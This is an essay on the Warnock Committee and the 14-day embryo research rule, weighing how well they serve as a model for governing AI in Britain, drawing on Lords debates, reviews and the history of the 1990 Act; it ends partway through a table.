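# The Warnock Committee and the 14-day rule as a model for governing AI

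## What the Warnock Committee proposed and why it is cited for AI

The Warnock Committee was a British government inquiry into fertility treatment and human embryo research, which the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. Its best-known proposal became the 14-day rule, a legal ban on keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout. Parliament put the rule into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). For about a decade, British politicians and writers have cited this history as a precedent for governing artificial intelligence. Some want an inquiry like Warnock's, some want a regulator like the HFEA, and some want a line that developers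 may not cross.

### IVF and the lack of a law

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is fertilisation outside the body. The woman usually takes drugs that bring several eggs to maturity at once. Doctors collect the eggs, fertilise them with sperm in a dish and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. The birth of the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, in Oldham on 25 July 1978 made news around the world. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, so it also gave scientists a supply of living human embryos to study, which they had rarely had before.

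IVF in Britain was largely unregulated at the time, both in statute and in the rules of the National Health Service, according to *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, a summary held by Arizona State University. The IVF pioneer Robert Edwards had wanted someone at least to consider regulation more than a decade earlier, according to *Mary Warnock*, Graham's (2021) biography of the committee's chair.

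The government set up the committee in July 1982. Its members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. Norman Fowler, then Secretary of State for Social Services, gave its terms of reference in a written answer in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The committee was to look at recent and possible future developments in human fertilisation and embryology and decide what policies and safeguards the country needed, taking into account the social, ethical and legal implications. Its remit excluded abortion and contraception.

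### What the committee recommended

The committee found IVF, egg and embryo donation, and artificial insemination ethically acceptable as long as the state strictly controlled them. In its foreword, it refused to base this conclusion on a tally of benefits and harms, arguing that no total of social good could show whether a practice was right. This refusal explains much of the report's current appeal to people who worry about AI.

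Its main proposals for control were these:

- A new statutory body, independent of government and with a substantial lay membership, would license and inspect fertility clinics, private ones as well as those of the health service, and would license research.
- Scientists could do research on human embryos only under licence, and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation.
- Criminal penalties would back the rules. Research without a licence or past the limit would be an offence, and so would running a surrogacy agency, though private individuals who entered a surrogacy arrangement would not face prosecution.

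Three groups of members attached statements of dissent. The government did not adopt the proposals on the spot either. Fowler praised the report, predicted strong disagreement with parts of it and invited comments until the end of the year. The law took six years more:

- **July 1978:** Louise Brown's birth.
- **July 1982:** The government appoints the committee.
- **18 July 1984:** The government publishes the report and opens a consultation.
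- **1990:** Parliament passes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act.
- **1991:** The HFEA begins work, the first body of its kind in the world according to The New World's *Critical Mass*.
- **2008:** Parliament amends the Act.
- **2015:** Parliament makes lawful, for the first time anywhere, treatments that prevent a child from inheriting serious mitochondrial disease.
- **2023:** The HFEA asks the government to modernise the Act, while keeping what HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* calls the "broad settlement" of the Warnock Report.
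- **2026:** The Nuffield Council on Bioethics prepares evidence for ministers on possible changes to the rules for embryo research, with publication due in the autumn.

### From embryos to algorithms

The early proposals for AI borrowed Warnock's idea of a regulator. In February 2016 Geoff Mulgan, then head of the innovation foundation Nesta, proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk at the Alan Turing Institute in London. It would be a public body that could question developers and inspect what they built. Mulgan cited human fertilisation as a field where institutions had earned public trust and an industry had then grown, and contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where distrust had held back progress.

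Two years later the idea came close to government policy. When ministers launched the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara told the Lords that he and his colleagues had first pressed for such a centre with the HFEA in mind as the model. The exchange, in Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), also shows that the centre kept little of that model. The HFEA can refuse a licence, but the new centre opened as an advisory committee without statutory powers, and Stevenson asked whether it could even demand information from the large technology companies.

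Lord Clement-Jones has since said that the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee recommended "the Warnock approach" in the same year and that governments failed to follow it. It is unclear how much of the approach he means. The committee's *AI in the UK* (2018) reports that members had heard persuasive arguments against AI-specific regulation, so the committee is very unlikely to have wanted a licensing statute like the 1990 Act.

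The fullest case for the comparison is Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024). Harding directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. According to her publisher, Princeton University Press, she was formerly global head of policy at Google DeepMind and an adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister. The book covers the histories of IVF, the space race and the internet, which Harding offers in place of the usual comparison with the atomic bomb. In her own summary, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding explains that the politics of each case interests her more than the technical detail, because in each one scientists and politicians worked with the public to steer a new technology.

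Harding also argues that Warnock's clear moral lines and practical rules on IVF encouraged investment in the British life sciences, contrary to the common view that regulation scares it off. Ruth Aylett, who reviewed the book for the Morning Star, sees a political benefit too, because agreed rules took IVF out of party conflict in Britain, while it is still contested in the United States. The regulator makes a similar claim on its own behalf. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) describes the Act as a robust but flexible framework in which British bioscience could flourish, and cites the mitochondrial treatments and the licensing of gene editing in embryos as proof.

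Those achievements show that the law allowed the science, but not that it caused the growth. The number of IVF babies does not show this either. Seen & Unseen (2025) puts the total at about 400,000 in the United Kingdom and over 10 million worldwide, so about 96 per cent of these births happened under other countries' rules, or under very little regulation.

### The Lords debates of January 2026

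Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records a debate on 8 January about whether the most advanced AI systems would stay under human control. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer (not the Harding who wrote *AI Needs You*), drew the comparison with Warnock. She said that Warnock and her colleagues had managed to "settle public opinion on what ought to be done", as distinct from what scientists could do, and that the 14-day rule had lasted 40 years. She said the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did good scientific work in finding out what the models do, but that someone also had to ask what they should do. For that, she wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a social and moral framework first and a legal one after it.

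Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that AI has uses in every part of the economy and that Britain should therefore regulate most of it at the point of use, through the bodies that already oversee each sector (also in Hansard). When Clement-Jones objected that this let the developers of general-purpose models avoid regulation, Leong said that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate. Later, when Baroness Kidron asked about copyright and the dominance of American companies, he said that he personally doubted whether a single AI bill could cover everything. He promised to write to peers whose questions he had not reached, and he said nothing about Warnock.

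Baroness Harding tried again on 26 January, asking directly whether the government would consider a similar commission to set ethical frameworks for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, the minister answered that the AI Security Institute already studied both the science and its implications, worked with other research institutes and published its findings. That answer addressed research, but Baroness Harding had asked who would decide what is acceptable, which the institute has no mandate to do.

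Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He repeated Baroness Harding's example but emphasised the timing of Warnock's proposal (Hansard, 2026). Warnock proposed a limit of 14 days when embryos survived in the laboratory for only two days, he said, and so thought the moral question through before the technology existed. He added that the framework became a national competitive advantage, and that Britain could gain the same advantage by taking a lead on superintelligence.

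Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was almost four when the government appointed the committee, so Hunt is wrong to say that a standard for IVF was set long before science made the practice possible. By 1984 the members had more than three years of results from Bourn Hall, a clinic near Cambridge, and regarded IVF as an established treatment. The two-day figure is also too low, since Edwards and his colleagues had grown human embryos for about five days by 1971. Hunt's point does hold in a narrower form, because nobody had yet kept an embryo alive for 14 days and the limit therefore stopped no experiment that anyone could then perform.

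Other speakers disagreed about what to do next. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred Baroness Harding's commission, which he suggested the Alan Turing Institute could run. He also wanted ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers to test models. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, restated its policy of regulating AI at the point of use and said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She declined to speculate about legislation and did not mention Warnock or a commission.

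The government has kept to that position. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's view that a ban was not the right approach. Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that the AI Security Institute was not a regulator. The first of the ten gaps it listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds, and filling that gap is close to the job Baroness Harding wanted a new Warnock to do.

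### Doubts about the comparison

Reviewers of *AI Needs You* have liked its aims more than its analogies. Williams, in *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, agrees that the public and its governments should set limits on AI but finds the historical examples "unconvincing". He objects that one country's solution on IVF may be a poor guide for a global industry, and that Britain took years to reach it. The Act came eight years after the committee was appointed. Eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a text generator that now looks primitive. Aylett thinks the case studies are worth reading but complains that the book's "we" who control technology means official society and leaves out the labour movement. The same complaint can be made about a committee of professionals chosen by ministers.

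Lord Markham's speech on 29 January strengthens the objection about borders, although he was arguing against a one-sided moratorium and did not discuss Warnock. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, and that a country that held back might only let a hostile state or a terrorist group build it first. By contrast, a foreign laboratory that kept an embryo for 20 days would not have made anyone in Britain less safe, so a national limit on embryo research could work without international agreement. The advocates seem to accept this difference, because they use other precedents for the international part of their case. Verity Harding cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and Hunt cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear agreements of the 1980s.

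The advocates' case is also incomplete, because none of the peers who invoked Warnock in January named anything in AI that a regulator could count the way an embryologist counts days.

Whether the precedent deserves its reputation depends on three historical claims. Baroness Harding claims that the inquiry settled opinion, which can be tested against what the public and Parliament did in the six years between the report and the Act. Hunt's claim, in its corrected form, is that the committee set the limit before researchers could reach it. This matters for AI only if the limit also held once they could. Verity Harding claims that clear regulation helped the science, which requires evidence that the licensing system gave researchers something they would not otherwise have had.

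## The inquiry: how the committee and Parliament reached a decision

Baroness Harding's claim that Warnock settled public opinion fits the years after 1990 better than the years before. In February 1985, seven months after the report came out, the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped all embryo research. Five years later, MPs voted by a wide margin to allow it. The committee's work explains part of that reversal, and a long campaign by scientists explains much of the rest.

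### Who sat on the committee

Civil servants chose the members mainly by category. Warnock (2001), in *Anne McLaren as Teacher*, recalled that they listed the points of view the inquiry should include, then looked for people to match. They wanted an obstetrician, a general practitioner, a Roman Catholic, someone who understood Muslim law, and two family lawyers, one for England and one for Scotland. None of them was accountable to any outside group. Warnock vetoed one candidate, and when the minister asked why, she could say only that the man gave her the creeps.

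Six of the sixteen members were doctors. Graham (2021), in the biography chapter *Infertility*, picks out the gynaecologist Josephine Barnes, the psychiatrist Ken Rawnsley and the neurologist John Marshall, who was the Catholic member. David Davies, a scientist, had edited the journal *Nature*, and Anne McLaren directed the Mammalian Development Unit of the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money.

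Warnock had almost no scientific education, but she came to think that a philosopher had been the right choice to chair the committee. Many years later she told BioNews that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a doctor or a scientist in the role, and that a lawyer would have been a bit suspect too. The committee learned its biology from McLaren, a member who worked in the field and later campaigned for research to continue. At the second meeting McLaren lectured on how an embryo develops. Most people outside science then pictured a tiny curled-up baby, an image that one campaign group used as its logo, and McLaren explained that for the first week or two the embryo is a cluster of barely differentiated cells. She also drafted the report's account of early development, from which, according to Warnock, the committee derived the 14-day limit.

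Warnock had chaired a Home Office committee on laboratory animals, and she came to the inquiry thinking the most likely answer was a licensing system backed by inspection and penalties.

### How the committee used evidence

The committee spent about a year taking evidence. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, reports that nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field responded, 21 of whom gave evidence in person, and that the public sent a further 695 letters and submissions. Graham gives a lower total of 400.

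Warnock found the written evidence so repetitive that she struggled to stay awake while reading it. Graham thought the oral evidence was more helpful because members could test it in discussion. It also had absurd moments. In Belfast, the representatives of four churches came in by four separate doors, gave almost identical evidence in each other's hearing and left by the same doors. Davies also canvassed opinion independently, raising the issues at Women's Institutes, Mothers' Unions and political meetings in North Devon, where he lived, and asking youngsters on youth opportunities programmes what they thought.

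Hammond-Browning found 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations. Of these, 33 supported the research, 36 opposed it and 28 took no clear position, so a count of submissions could not have produced the committee's answer. The majority in effect accepted the view that an embryo's value grows as it develops, which only one body, the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, had clearly set out. The committee did not explain in its report what weight members gave to any submission. The government never published the evidence, and the Commons library has since mislaid most of its copy. The committee regretted that it had heard from too few minority groups.

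Judging by this record, experts and professionals deliberated among themselves and invited the public to write in. Ordinary citizens took no part in the discussions and could not see how their letters affected the result.

### Where the members disagreed

All sixteen members agreed that the human embryo should have some protection in law. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the key decision on research to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when they took the primitive streak as the basis for a limit. Seven members nevertheless signed formal dissents on research:

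- **Three members, Marshall among them, opposed research that destroys embryos.** They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it.
- **Four members objected to creating embryos for research.** They accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

The committee supported some licensed research by thirteen to three, but creating embryos for research by only nine to seven. Michael Meacher, who opened for the opposition in the first Commons debate, drew attention to the seven dissenting signatures (Hansard, 1984). In a separate dissent, a minority wanted the state to regulate surrogacy in the same way as sperm donation.

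The splits might have been wider under another chair. Marshall remembered that when members could not agree, Warnock would suggest leaving the point for later, and that much of the disagreement had disappeared by the time they returned to it.

### Warnock's view of the task

In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) wrote that such a committee's job was to recommend a law, which must be definite and must bind even people who reject its ethical basis. However sound its ethics, a proposal was no use if Parliament would never pass it or nobody could enforce it. She therefore followed the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in asking whether each practice was wrong and, if so, whether it would be right for the law to prevent it.

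The two answers could differ. Many people disliked artificial insemination by donor, but a woman can do it at home, so a ban would have meant searching private houses for evidence and would have driven the practice underground. The committee preferred licensed clinics that screened donors and kept records. Most members thought surrogacy was wrong, yet they aimed the criminal law only at the agencies, because they believed that nearly the whole country agreed with them about agencies and that such a law would work.

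Embryo research was harder, since it destroys the embryo and nobody could call it a private matter. Warnock began by rejecting questions she thought misleading. Asking when life begins didn't help, she argued, because eggs and sperm are also alive and human. Nor could facts alone settle whether an embryo is a person, because calling something a person already involves deciding how to treat it. The remaining question was how a society ought to treat an embryo.

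Robert Edwards defended embryo research on utilitarian grounds, arguing that early embryos feel no pain and that research on them brings great benefits. Warnock accepted the benefits but rejected pain as the test. That test would allow a scientist to keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which no one would tolerate. She judged that destroying an embryo before 14 days had no moral significance, and described this judgement as "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental". She did not regard this as a weakness, because she thought morality could not survive without sentiment.

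A committee of moral experts would not help if nobody could prove the answer. The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-author Deane Wells had suggested appointing people trained in ethical reasoning. Warnock replied that no one gives up a belief about birth or death because an expert has ruled against it. She also thought it right that her committee had not given ministers a unanimous answer, because an undivided committee would have been unrepresentative. The committee could instead offer a practical law "to which, whatever their mental reservations, everyone would be prepared to consent".

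Warnock wanted to describe practices as right or wrong, but the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote "appropriate" and "inappropriate" in the drafts. Warnock hated the euphemism at first. Graham writes that she changed her mind because people on the losing side would find legislation easier to accept if nobody had called them immoral.

Critics thought the committee had replaced ethics with compromise. The philosopher John Harris called its refusal to define the embryo's status an evasion. The anti-abortion group LIFE argued that nobody can know how to treat a thing without first knowing what it is. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Sir Bernard Braine asked how a civilised society could treat an embryo as a piece of jelly on the 13th day and as a person one minute after midnight on the 14th.

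Hammond-Browning answers that the law can decide how to treat something without defining its moral status, and has long done so with the foetus. A ruling on moral status would also have threatened the abortion law, which lay outside the committee's remit. This is a good defence of the committee's method, but it does not make the result a compromise. Warnock conceded that there was no halfway point between controlled research and none. A 14-day limit gave almost nothing to anyone who believed that an embryo had the rights of a child. Her position therefore depends on people being genuinely willing to live under the law, since the law does not rest on proof.

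A committee can misjudge that willingness, as surrogacy shows. Warnock was confident that the vast majority agreed with her, and cited a questionnaire in the magazine Woman in which over 90 per cent apparently opposed commercial surrogacy. Yet according to Graham, it became clear soon after the report's publication that people did not widely share her abhorrence of surrogate births in themselves. In her nineties she told the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics, that she felt "rather ashamed" of her stance.

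### From Powell's bill to the 1990 Act

Parliament had certainly not consented to embryo research in 1984. In the Lords that October, the judge Lord Denning argued that the law should protect a human being from the moment of fertilisation. When the Commons debated the report on 23 November, Fowler insisted that the government had no fixed view. Braine called the report's general effect repellent. Meacher supported licensed research, but even he doubted that Parliament should write a fixed number of days into statute.

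The government's consultation also went badly for the committee. On embryo research, Hammond-Browning counts 49 responses that clearly disagreed with the report and 35 that agreed, though people who object have more reason to write. Evidence from organisations that responded both before and after publication is more informative. The Royal College of General Practitioners had opposed embryo research but became neutral, and expected the proposed licensing body to deal with the ethics. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had been willing to allow research that benefited the embryo being studied, but rejected all embryo research after reading the report.

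Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, tried to turn this hostility into law. His Unborn Children (Protection) Bill would have banned any experimental use of IVF embryos, and it won its first Commons vote easily. But it was a private member's bill, with little parliamentary time, and its opponents delayed it until that time ran out.

The scale of the defeat led scientists to organise a campaign. Nature published articles defending research, and supporters formed a group called Progress to make the case to the public. McLaren spent more than five years explaining the science to audiences ranging from schoolchildren to MPs. Warnock gives her most of the credit for the eventual result.

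The argument for research also changed. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history of the dispute Hammond-Browning draws on, found that genetic disease was a minor theme in the early debates and often the central one later. The case for research grew stronger in April 1990, four days before the decisive Commons vote, when Alan Handyside and colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital reported in Nature the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. Mulkay also points to the scientists' unity at a time when religious opinion was dividing. Warnock considered the Archbishop of York, John Habgood, a former biologist, the most effective speaker for research in the Lords.

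The government left the decision to Parliament. Its bill contained two alternative clauses, one prohibiting embryo research and the other allowing it under licence up to 14 days, and members voted according to conscience.

| Vote | For allowing research | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, February 1985 (Powell's bill) | 66 | 238 |
| Lords, February 1990 | 234 | 80 |
| Commons, April 1990 | 364 | 193 |

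Between the two Commons votes, the number against research fell by only 45, while the number in favour rose by almost 300. The 1987 general election changed the membership, so the totals cannot show how individual MPs changed their votes. But they suggest that the campaign succeeded more by getting MPs who had not voted in 1985 to vote than by persuading those who had voted for Powell's bill.

Over a third of the MPs who voted in 1990 still wanted a ban, and Hammond-Browning notes that people argue again for protecting the embryo from conception whenever Parliament reopens the legislation. Baroness Harding is therefore right about the law but only partly right about opinion. Opinion did shift, as McLaren observed from polls and debates in 1989, but during the campaign, well after the inquiry had finished. The committee contributed a proposal definite enough for a majority to accept eventually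 and for the minority to tolerate.

### An inquiry into AI

The commission that Baroness Harding proposed would need an independent teacher, as McLaren was for the Warnock Committee. McLaren worked for a public research council and had no fertility business to protect. Much of the knowledge about frontier AI belongs to the companies that sell it, and the AI Security Institute is probably the best place in Britain to look for such a teacher. The commission would also need a narrower question than an ethical framework for superintelligence, which MPs could not yet vote for or against. The Warnock Committee could leave abortion aside, and by 1990 the dispute over research had come down to a choice between two clauses.

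Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a permanent duty to involve the public. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that he reintroduced in March 2025, would create an AI Authority. Clause 6 would require the authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult the public on how best to do so. The Warnock Committee had no comparable duty and mostly waited for people to write, but its consultation fed into a report with 63 recommendations on which ministers had to decide. Clause 6 does not tie the engagement to any particular decision, so the authority could comply without the public's views having any effect.

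Recent exercises in public deliberation address another weakness of the 1980s model. Warnock worried that the most certain people are usually the most vocal, and that their views are mistaken for public opinion. Choosing participants by lot reduces that problem. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel on AI, in which eleven members of the public followed events around the government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. In the same year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Unlike the British panel, the American participants influenced a real system, but Anthropic decided how to use their answers. A small group's conclusions also do not persuade everyone else. In the 1980s,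 persuading the public took years of lectures, press coverage and parliamentary argument.

An inquiry into AI may not have that much time. Even the Warnock Committee had trouble keeping up with its subject. One member, Jean Walker, remarked that frozen embryos did not exist when the inquiry started and that the first baby from one had been born before it finished. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a two-year inquiry would see about two and a half times as much progress as those 19 months did, and the eight years from Warnock's appointment to the Act would see about ten times as much. The estimate covers only one company and tasks with a clear goal, and nobody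 knows whether the rate will last. But even at the earlier pace, a commission appointed now on Warnock's timetable would lead to a law for systems very unlike the ones it had studied.

The delay did limited harm in the 1980s, because researchers could not yet keep embryos alive for 14 days and a voluntary licensing scheme operated in the meantime. An AI commission would have to propose interim rules from the start. Parliament can act quickly when it agrees, as it did when it banned commercial surrogacy agencies within a year of the report. But Warnock later thought the committee could have done better on surrogacy.

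## The limit: why 14 days, and what happened when research reached it

The 14-day limit that the committee proposed for embryo research is still the law. For 26 years after the 1990 Act, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough to break it. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive almost to the limit. Since then, the HFEA and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, have both recommended moving it.

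### How the committee chose the primitive streak

On 9 November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on embryo research. It began with a tally of letters, which Franklin found in files the government opened in 2016. The tally recorded 284 correspondents who objected to experiments on embryos, 123 who opposed IVF or surrogacy, and eight who supported IVF. Most members still wanted to allow some research. Warnock had told the civil servants privately that she could find no objection to experiments at any stage, but Croft, the committee's secretary, thought Warnock recognised that public feeling required a cut-off.

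The civil servants listed three possible limits: five to six days, when an embryo in the womb begins to implant; 11 to 12 days, when implantation ends; and 14 days. Outsiders had suggested later limits, with the Home Office's chief inspector proposing 20 days. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought 17 days might be appropriate. An American government advisory board had already proposed 14 days in 1979.

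The civil servants also warned against choosing a limit just because embryos could not yet survive beyond it, since a technical breakthrough would remove the reason for it. The members needed to base the limit on a difference in the embryo itself. According to an annex to one of the papers, most cells of the early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and only a small group becomes "the embryo proper". Franklin thinks this account came from McLaren, whose discussion paper has disappeared. The primitive streak forms within that small group of cells.

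At the November meeting, the members agreed on this biological basis but not on a number of days. They agreed on 14 days in December, after some of them said that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable, and they decided to mention the streak as well.

In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, Warnock explained why the limit had to be a number. Crossing it would be a crime, so it had to be beyond dispute, and nobody could dispute a count of days. If the law named only a stage of development, another scientist could propose a more important stage, or a researcher could claim that a particular embryo was developing late.

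### What each reason supports

As Croft remembered it, the argument that persuaded most members was about individuality. Until the streak forms, an embryo can still split into identical twins, and nobody can tell whether it will produce one individual, two or none. This supports a limit at about day 14 or 15 if what matters is when a particular individual begins. Opponents of research didn't have to accept that premise, because an embryo that might become two people is not obviously worth less than one that can become only one person.

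Someone concerned only about pain would have no reason to set the limit as early as 14 days. The Royal College chose 17 days because early neural development begins then, and the committee put the beginnings of the central nervous system at 22 to 23 days, so an embryo of 14 days cannot feel anything. Accounts differ on how much weight the committee gave to sentience. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) lists it among the reasons for the limit. Jonathan Montgomery, who led the council's 2016 workshop on the rule, wrote that the Warnock Report did not explicitly use it to justify 14 days.

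Ease of counting is a reason to set the limit as a number of days, but any whole number would be as easy to count. Warnock wrote that the exact number was not the point. In her interview with Franklin, Croft called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous" because an embryo does not become special at any one moment. Of the reasons given, only the one about twins favours 14 days over 10 or 17.

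### How the law counts the days

Under the 1990 Act, no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The streak legally counts as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest, "beginning with the day when the gametes [eggs and sperm] are mixed" and excluding any time in storage.

Suppose an embryologist mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March. If nobody freezes the embryo, the last lawful day is 14 March. Suppose instead that the laboratory freezes it at the end of day 5, 5 March, and thaws it on the morning of 10 June. The day of thawing counts as day 6, so the limit falls at the end of 18 June, three and a half months after fertilisation. If the primitive streak appears on 17 June, the research must stop at once, because 14 days is only the maximum. An inspector can check all this with little more than dated records.

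Scientists later learned to create embryos by cloning, without mixing eggs and sperm. *Activities governed by the Act* therefore now counts the 14 days from "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began".

### The experiments of 2016

When the committee proposed the rule, laboratories could keep embryos alive for five or six days, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. By the mid-2010s they could manage seven to nine. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported a method that roughly doubled that time. Their embryos attached themselves to the dish and went on organising their tissues without contact with a womb. Each team kept at least one embryo alive until the 14-day limit, and then destroyed it. The Cambridge team had to do so by law, while the Rockefeller team followed American guidelines.

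*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) puts the embryos' age at about 13 days, while the Nuffield Council puts it at 14. The figures are compatible because, in law, an embryo reaches its 14th day when it is 13 days old.

### Whether the rule lasted because it cost nothing

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, thinks the rule at first restricted scientists little, if at all, and that they began asking for an extension once they could use one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she suggests that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would accept. The timing supports her, since *Nature* printed a call to revisit the rule in 2016, in the same volume as the Rockefeller experiment.

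The rule's survival until 2016 is therefore weak evidence of its strength, and the ten years since are a better test. The Nuffield Council thinks laboratories have probably been able to grow embryos past 14 days for most of that time. Researchers have responded by asking Parliament for a new law, and the old one still applies. Lord Hunt's claim about timing, once corrected, is therefore right, because the limit held when researchers reached it. It is harder to know whether it would have held without criminal penalties.

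Researchers also gave something up under the rule. In 1990 the alternative before MPs was a ban, and scientists gained permission for early research by giving up later research that they could not yet do. In the Nuffield Council on Bioethics papers, Montgomery points out that the limit also narrowed the argument in Parliament. When members worried about babies grown entirely in laboratories, ministers could answer that the bill would make this a crime.

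This makes an extension more awkward, because opponents of embryo research can say that scientists now want to take back their side of the bargain. Some of those opponents also see the start of a slippery slope, with each new limit lasting only until somebody can reach it. The Nuffield Council replies with the bioethicist Sarah Chan's argument that the rule works as a fence, where society can stop and decide whether to go on. That is a fair description of the past ten years, but such a fence is useful only if society can also decide not to go on.

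### The push for a longer limit

The workshop that Montgomery led in December 2016 found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from a longer limit, and Montgomery concluded that there was not yet a clear case for changing the law. Some participants wanted scientists to first deliver what research within the 14-day limit had promised. Others thought this misunderstood science, because researchers never finish one stage before starting the next.

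By 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, had recommended extending the limit, citing the advances since 1990 and Britain's position as a country where science could flourish. Its announcement gave no figure, but BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported the proposed limit as 28 days. That figure was chosen because from about day 28 scientists can study tissue that patients donate after a miscarriage or termination, but they can observe almost nothing directly in the two weeks before that.

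This reason differs in kind from the committee's. No development at 28 days changes the embryo's standing, and by then it has passed every marker the committee discussed. The streak has formed, the nervous system has begun to develop and the heart has probably started to beat. Parliament would be extending the limit because of what researchers could learn, and would need a new reason for them to stop at 28 days.

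In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a 30-day limit. Its public dialogue was far more thorough than anything the Warnock Committee attempted. First, 135 people took part in community conversations, including people with relevant experience and members of groups often overlooked in medical research. A citizens' summit followed, with 110 people drawn from a polling company's panel to reflect the British population. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) describes six sessions and 25 hours of learning and discussion.

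Participants also explored fictional scenes set in three possible futures, collected in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*. In one scene, a Christian father and his daughter disagree about embryo research, and in another a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about research into recurrent miscarriage.

Smajdor questions what such participants can know. She argues that the prospect of medical benefits influenced them, but that they heard about those benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain from a longer limit. Scientists made similar promises about embryonic stem cells, and she thinks those promises now look exaggerated.

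Norah Fogarty of King's College London defends the process in the same Science Media Centre collection. She agrees that this is an ethical question for society, and says that 110 people is a normal size for such an exercise. She adds that the public wants research into miscarriage, stillbirth and congenital conditions, and that scientists must study the stages at which these problems arise. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomes the proposal as long as oversight is strict, and he trusts the HFEA to ensure that.

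Fogarty responds well to doubts about whether the summit was representative, but Smajdor objects to the information participants were given, and a larger summit would have the same problem. The organisers did present alternatives to embryo research and a range of views, which helps. Support for a longer limit, which only Parliament can introduce, also predates the summit. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it at 14, and 10 per cent wanted a complete ban.

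### Embryo models

Scientists can now also avoid the limit lawfully by using embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that imitate embryos. No egg is fertilised, so a count from fertilisation never begins. The newer wording about the process of creation would supply a first day, but it applies only to an "embryo", and models do not qualify. Fleischer, in *'No nameless horrors'*, gives two reasons: they differ physically from embryos, and they cannot develop into a human being.

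A 14-day limit would work badly for embryo models even if the law covered them. A model can skip some early stages, so its age in the dish may reveal little about how developed it is. Some models already have a heartbeat and traces of blood, which an ordinary embryo acquires only after day 14. Moran (2024) reported in *UK bioethics council seeks updated regulations for embryo models* that the Nuffield Council called for legislation in November 2024. The 1990 Act also allows regulations that widen the definition of an embryo, so ministers could bring the models under the law more quickly that way if Parliament agrees.

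### What a regulator could count in AI

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, gives a general account of this kind of failure. It examines rules that use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for safe driving. Such a rule can catch harmless cases or miss harmful ones, and it often gets worse as technology changes.

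The 14-day limit has aged well because embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1984. A count of days still indicates the stage an embryo has reached, and embryo models cause trouble because for them it does not. Any equivalent for AI needs a similarly stable connection between the thing counted and the danger. These are the main candidates:

| Measure | What is counted | Who counts |
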